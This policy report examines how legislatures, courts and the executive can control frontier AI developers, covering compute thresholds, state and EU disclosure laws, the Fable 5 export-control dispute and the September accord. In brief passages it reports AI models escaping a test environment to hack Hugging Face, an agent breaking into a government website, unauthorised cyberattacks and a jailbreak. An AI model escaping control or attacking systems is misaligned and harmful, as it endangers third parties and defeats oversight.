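# How legislatures can control powerful AI companies, and whether it is easier before transformative AI

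## The companies, the technology and the lawmakers

A small group of companies, most of them American, trains the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since 2023 lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and several US states have been working out what those companies should have to disclose, what they may release, and who is liable for any damage their systems cause. The companies' own position has shifted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for governments to license powerful models. A year later the industry strongly opposed a California safety bill, and the governor vetoed it.

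People disagree about when to legislate as well as what to put into law. Some hold that a legislature can win more concessions from these companies now, while they still depend on human staff, than it could once AI does most work.

### Who builds the models, and why so few

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The leading developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google (maker of Gemini). Meta and xAI also train frontier models. xAI makes Grok and belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

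The list is short mainly because computing is so expensive. Training a model means running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer then pays again to run the finished model for customers. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, put Anthropic's fixed or minimum computing commitments at nearly $266 billion, with roughly another $321 billion in signed leases that have yet to start. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, expects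 capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion this year, a forecast it raised because of AI, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

DeepSeek is probably a weaker counterexample than it looks. Its R1 model of January 2025 supposedly cost about $6 million to train, but that figure excludes the hundreds of experiments leading up to the final training run. According to CSIS, those experiments seem to have cost far more.

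Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia and AMD design the processors, Broadcom designs custom chips, Micron supplies memory and TSMC does the manufacturing. Nvidia is worth about $3.35 trillion, according to figures in Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*. These suppliers also own shares in their customers. When Anthropic went public, all five agreed, along with Google and Microsoft, to buy $26 billion of its shares, mostly non-voting. The developers also rent computing capacity from each other. SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by leasing capacity to companies that include Anthropic and Google, according to Sriram (2026) in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, customer and competitor. A legislature that regulates one of these firms will usually affect the finances of several others.

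The remaining bottleneck is staff. AI developers need a particular kind of researcher rather than large numbers of people, and some of the major ones have few employees compared with other firms of their importance. Anthropic lists hiring and keeping employees among the uses of the money it has just raised.

That money came from the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, for about $81 billion. SpaceX had set the previous record in June with about $75 billion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

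| Company | Latest revenue | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $128 billion, July to September 2026 | $3.46 trillion, early December | TheWrap; Mint |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $14.6 billion, July to September 2026, of which AI $7.6 billion | About $1.95 trillion, mid-November | Sriram; Marketplace |
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion, January to September 2026 | About $1.75 trillion, first day's close | Observer; Marketplace |
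| OpenAI | About $50 billion annualized, end of November 2026 | $1.25 trillion, latest private financing | Hindustan Times |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Alphabet still makes about half its revenue from search and related business. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion includes shares it has promised but not yet issued; by early December the share price was 45% above the offer price, which implies about $2.2 trillion on the same basis. "Annualized" revenue is typically one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and companies differ in what they count. In September, media reports put OpenAI's figure at $70 billion, while the company's own documents put it close to $50 billion. The gap apparently came from counting sales through partners in full, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

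The speed at which AI companies grow matters as much as their size. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). A lawmaker who began drafting a bill in January was writing about a company with roughly a seventh of the revenue it would have by the end of July.

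### What the models can do

Two years ago most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. Frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and write their developers' internal code, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December. Nearly 12,000 customers each spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from around 950 a year earlier. Grandhi attributes much of the growth to Claude Code, a programming tool, as AI agents take on longer and harder tasks. The same skill also creates security risks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems without human help. Oversight is also getting harder, because more of the work happens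 without people and the models' reasoning is less visible.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI has not yet had effects on that scale. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while the International AI Safety Report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by ability, as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The two could come years apart, because a system might match people at nearly everything and still take a long time to spread through the economy. Experts disagree about how long that would take.

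### Where the law draws the line

A company needs to know beforehand whether a law covers it, so "most capable" and "transformative" are poor words for a statute. Lawmakers use thresholds instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned after his veto, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision.

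For AI the usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used that number, and most US state bills have kept it. California's SB 53 adds a revenue test: its heaviest duties fall on developers that also had annual gross revenue of $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, in its final version, does much the same. The European Union's AI Act sets its line for the heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue condition.

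The case for a compute test is mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and its effect on the public only after release. A legislature that wants duties to apply during training therefore has few alternatives. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and the data centre's operator may be able to check the developer's figure. The revenue test spares start-ups and universities the cost of compliance.

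Compute is a weak measure of danger, though. Better algorithms get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Developers now use more of their compute to let finished models think for longer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also makes it harder to decide how much compute to attribute to a model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should never be the only test and works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. They are also wary of tests based on general properties of a company, since small firms can build influential and risky models. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $41 million in 2023, so a $500 million revenue test would have exempted it throughout 2024.

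Outsiders can only estimate how much computing went into a model, which leaves the companies as the main authority on whether the law applies to them. As of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that in practice the American laws would cover only those two companies, but that probably takes a list based on estimates too literally. California's vetoed bill paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 65 times that amount, $6.5 billion, on computing beyond what it needed to serve paying customers, and it would be odd if none of that had gone into a training run above 10^26 operations. Earlier AI rules in New York also let businesses decide for themselves whether they were covered,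 and a great many decided they were not.

Europe has a partial remedy. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to get a new law from the legislature first. That is slower but keeps the decision with elected legislators.

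### From statute to enforcement

Several public bodies are involved in making and enforcing a law that binds companies. The legislature passes a bill that sets out who owes which duties, and in the US the president or a governor signs or vetoes it. Where the act leaves details open, an agency fills them in. A US federal agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule that has the force of law. The agency or an attorney general must then read companies' filings, demand documents or carry out inspections to find out whether they comply. Companies that object can sue. An authority that proves a breach can seek a penalty, usually a fine or an order to stop.

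Much of a law's detail can be settled after the vote, as it was with the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of the largest models, in broad terms, to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and keep the systems secure. A separate Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, supplies the working detail. For example, its deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to a person's health or property.

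Courts can later strike down a statute or the rules an agency makes under it. American judges check whether the agency stayed within the powers the statute gave it, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 they no longer defer to the agency's reading of unclear passages. They also check whether the statute is constitutional. A law that makes companies publish information can violate the First Amendment, which limits compelled speech as well as censorship. Precedent suggests that such a law is safer if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is modest, so its survival can depend on how the disclosure duty is worded.

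Without a statute, this machinery has little to work on. Biden's order set the first American compute threshold, but the next president rescinded it. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor risks but chose not to regulate how companies develop frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the government that took office in 2024 promised to do so but had not by mid-2025.

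Legislatures can do more than regulate. They set the budgets of the agencies that test and inspect models, and can attach conditions to government purchases. Their committees can summon executives. In early December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about a personal relationship that could have helped advanced chips reach China, AP reported. Legislatures can also tax the companies' profits, their computing or their owners' gains. They write company law too, which in the US is mostly state law. State legislators created the public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic uses, which requires directors to balance a stated mission against shareholders' returns.

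### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, which produces the Bletchley Declaration.
- **May 2024:** Leading developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts the AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
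- **January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **July 2025:** Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act. Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
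- **March 2026:** The White House sends Congress its recommendations for a national AI law.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order creating a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- **July 2026:** Illinois enacts SB 315.
- **September 2026:** Trump and the heads of the main AI companies sign their accord.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress from January 2027.
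- **December 2026:** The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act are before Congress, along with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. None is law.

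## What makes control of an AI company democratic

While those bills are pending, the White House has already used power over AI companies. In June 2026, without a vote in Congress, it forced one frontier developer to take its two best models offline and persuaded another to restrict a launch.

Control of a company is democratic when it rests on general law that an elected legislature makes, courts can review and voters can change. A general law covers every company that fits a description, so officials can't easily aim it at a firm they dislike, and companies can read it before they act. An elected legislature debates in public, and the opposition takes part. Courts, rather than the officials themselves, judge whether officials stayed within the law. Voters who dislike a rule can elect people who will repeal it, if they know what the rule says.

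*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, an auditor who can only warn doesn't have control, and neither does a regulator who can only publish reports, even if the law behind it is democratic.

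A rule can meet all these conditions and still be foolish. It can also meet them while leaving details to an agency, as long as the legislature has decided the agency's purpose and the limits of its powers.

This report does not count orders by the executive alone as democratic control, because a president can write one without hearing the opposition, direct it at one company and keep the details secret. Voters do elect presidents, and orders are even easier to reverse than statutes, as Trump showed when he rescinded Biden's AI order. But an election every four years is a weak check on any single order, and hardly any check on an order whose details voters can't see.

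California's SB 53 meets the democratic conditions but gives the state little control. It makes companies disclose what their models can do, and regulators can't use it to halt a release, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out. The federal actions of 2026 mostly fail the democratic conditions:

| Action | Who decided | Legal basis | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, September 2025 | California's legislature and governor | General statute | Companies, in court |
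| Model review scheme, June 2026 | The president; the NSA's director chooses the models | Executive order | The order gives nobody a right to sue |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Export statute of 2018, which may not cover them | Anyone harmed, on narrow grounds |
| Accord on AI safety, September 2026 | The president and six executives | None | Nobody |
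| Deadline for hiring auditors, December 2026 | The White House and the same companies | None | Nobody |

### Promises by companies

Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to selected operators of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them fix their security flaws. According to Just Security, no regulator could have demanded this, and no government could have stopped the company from doing the opposite. In September, OpenAI held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

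Both decisions look sensible. But the executives who made them could have reversed them, and a competitor with an equally dangerous model is free to choose differently. Some companies have a trust or a special class of shares meant to restrain their management, but the public doesn't elect the people who hold those powers.

A promise made to a government is more visible, though not much more binding. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only a handful commented publicly and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined. This doesn't mean the companies broke their commitments. *MIT Technology Review* had found some progress on security and on testing models by attacking them, and less on telling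 the public what the models could do. But because the commitments were voluntary, no one could have forced a company to fulfill the rest.

### The June order on model review

In the spring, the White House first asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently because it feared misuse and worried that the company lacked the computing power to serve both the additional customers and the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with the administration. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

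On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that put some of this in writing. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The order rules out mandatory licensing and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

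Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either term, according to someone familiar with the briefing. It seems to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Smaller developers fear that customers will move towards models that appear to have government approval.

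Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump in September to release the secret framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but argue that members of Congress need to see the framework while they write their own rules. They also argue that sharing it only with the largest companies invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should govern. While the framework stays secret, even a developer that is happy to cooperate is following rules that the public cannot read, so voters can't judge them.

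### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Trump had chosen voluntary review only ten days earlier.

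A report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, prompted the directive. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little evidence for judging it.

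The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials regularly use such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

The order relied on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it is doubtful that the Act authorizes it. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users never receive the technology. They send questions and get answers, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department decided in 2016 that potential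 access to technology is not a release, and that it treats cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

The government could reply that access counts as a release because it makes distillation possible, a practice Anthropic has complained about. It could also argue that an individual answer counts as controlled technology, for instance if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible for that reason. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly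 have needed to do if the law already covered it.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case would have been hard to win anyway, because the 2018 act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show something like a breach of the Constitution or a clear excess of power.

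The dispute ended through private negotiation. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the department let roughly 100 vetted US companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the commerce secretary reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic had by then blocked the jailbreak. The dispute left other developers with no published standard to follow, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities.

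The episode may also have made it harder for AI companies to refuse the government's "voluntary" requests, since they had just seen a rival lose its best products for two weeks. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI had not planned any such limit, but it agreed.

Anthropic did get a ruling in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended those measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic in August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*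 (2026). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence that "the record is slim." But in April an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend a designation made under a different rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

Courts can therefore protect a company from the executive even without a new AI law, but they need time. The export controls lasted 18 days, which is less than the 27 days Anthropic waited for its first injunction.

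Anthropic wants government to be able to block unsafe models under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic could still face the same sanction, but the government would publish its grounds and Anthropic would have a way to contest them.

### The September accord and the auditor deadline

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September has one page of text and one page of signatures. It lists four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes in detail. Each developer should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the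 company fixes any problems.

This is a reasonable outline of a safety system, but nobody has the power to enforce it. The accord sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Musk compared it to companies grading each other's homework, which he thought was better than each grading only its own.

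On 3 December officials met the signatories and added deadlines. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

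Setting dates helps, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company which auditor it has hired. But a company that misses the deadline has only broken a promise, not a law. Each company also hires the auditor that is supposed to find its faults, and none of the four layers lets that auditor stop a release. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, the accord increases scrutiny of the companies but not control over them.

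The accord could hinder or help legislation. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules five weeks before the midterm elections, when more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. It was also a shift for an administration whose former AI adviser had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text acknowledges "it may make sense to codify these steps". Companies that have agreed to external audits will find it harder to tell Congress that such audits are unworkable.

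### When the government is the danger

Some people worry more that government will be too strong than too weak. A regulator that can withhold approval from AI companies gives whoever runs it power over a technology that is very useful for surveillance, policing and war. Events in 2026 give this worry some support. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, and the NSA reportedly uses Mythos. A presidential memorandum signed the same month tells agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. An administration could use its power over product approvals to make a company drop such limits.

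AI could also remove a check inside government, which is that people can refuse orders. In South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, several military commanders did so, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Software built to obey would not refuse. A leader might use it to seize power, but a government could also do a lot of damage without going that far. For example, a system that combined tax, camera and purchased data to look for crimes would find thousands that nobody had noticed, and officials could pursue only those committed by their opponents.

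General rules are a partial safeguard because they make it harder to punish one company for refusing surveillance work. Another is to separate the regulator from the agencies that use AI to exert force. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight for this reason.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, goes further by proposing that Congress vote individually on the government's riskiest uses of AI. Congress would list protected uses, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To lift the ban for a particular system, the president would submit its description, test results, safeguards and permitted operators. Congress could amend the plan, add an expiry date and then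 pass an ordinary law approving only that system. Narrow AI tools and testing would have approval in advance. Officials and vendors who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

One obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. To address the lack of expertise, LawAI proposes a new congressional office with its own technical experts, divided between majority and minority staff. The default ban would reverse the effect of gridlock, because a system would stay off if Congress did nothing, whereas the executive can now mostly go ahead. Useful systems would also have to wait, perhaps for years. The proposal has other weaknesses. A Congress loyal to the president could approve almost anything, and the prosecutors who would enforce the ban work for the executive it is meant to restrain. Passing the proposal would also require the president's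 signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Forethought's proposals are more modest and probably easier to pass. They include logging government use of AI as official records, letting whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress, and giving Congress's auditors more capacity to inspect these AI systems. Congress has to pass a defence bill every year and can add such measures to it. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), that version would require the Pentagon to preserve human command responsibility when AI is involved in the use of force. That rule currently depends on a Pentagon directive, which the department could rescind at any time.

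### Citizens' panels

Elections are a crude way to find out what people want from AI, and some reformers would add panels of randomly chosen citizens. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of briefings, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The members would have time to study the subject, which most voters and many legislators lack, and they would not need campaign donations.

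Without the link to contracts, the council could only give advice, which a company could ignore. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because too few took part. Frazier's council would have authority over what the government buys, but only through procurement rules. Voters could not remove its members, so an elected legislature would still need the power to overrule or abolish the council.

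## Laws that make companies disclose what they build

A legislature cannot write sensible rules for systems it knows nothing about, and the company that trained a frontier model has most of the knowledge about it. Developers test new models and use them for their own work before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, so legislatures can't just wait for the release to learn about them. Two incidents in 2026 involved no customers. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an offline test environment, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

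Disclosure duties are also easier to pass than most other duties on AI companies. California's governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The big developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly required them to do so consistently and let the state penalize false ones.

### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follow it closely, often word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as a common state model.

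The European Union's AI Act puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and agents, and more on providers of the most advanced ones. Those duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
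|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | 10^25 operations, no revenue test |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No yearly audit, but the AI Office can test models itself |
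| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

For scale, $1 million is about twelve minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

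The state laws also require frontier developers with less revenue to report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would be breaking the law without risking a fine under it.

Bills before Congress would add national disclosure duties. All three states allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of compliance with state law. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

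### Registration

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. New York requires a new one every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the facts change. Both states will publish the list of registered companies and charge them the cost of administering the law. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

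This resembles licensing, except that neither act lists any ground on which officials could reject a completed statement. The duty to name owners is also weaker for listed companies, which must name only those with a stake of 50% or more, while private companies must name everyone with 5% or more. Anthropic went public six weeks before the duty starts, so it will have to name far fewer owners.

California has no register, so its officials depend on each company to recognise that SB 53 applies.

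### Safety frameworks and model reports

A safety framework is a developer's plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. All three states require a large developer to publish one, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

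These plans deal only with "catastrophic risk", which the laws define narrowly. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
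- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Job losses, addictive chatbots and most fraud fall outside the definition.

The company must also publish a transparency report for each new model, no later than the day of release. A large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the technical document it would have published anyway.

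The public gets no such report on a model that stays inside the company, but a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can choose a different "reasonable" schedule, whereas in New York the state's new AI office has to agree to one. The requirement has a gap, since a company that carried out no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise.

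The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate how well they follow their frameworks. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither California nor New York provides for routine inspections, so officials will probably catch a lie only when an employee reports it, an accident exposes it or the attorney general demands the company's files. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can compare the two versions.

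European regulators can check for themselves whether AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers to document their models, publish a summary of their training content and, for the most advanced models, address risks that include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can request technical documents and run its own evaluations, then demand corrections and issue fines. Investigators can also interview employees, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

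### Incident reports

A framework describes what a company expects to go wrong. Incident reports tell the state what actually did. The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
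- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers a near miss. Everything else requires that someone has already been hurt or that the damage is enormous.

In California, a company must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one did. Illinois also uses a 72-hour deadline and a reasonable-belief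 standard. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports stay secret, partly because a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker. Voters will see only anonymised annual totals and summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. With so few companies and presumably few incidents, those summaries may have to be very vague to stay anonymous.

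### Independent audits

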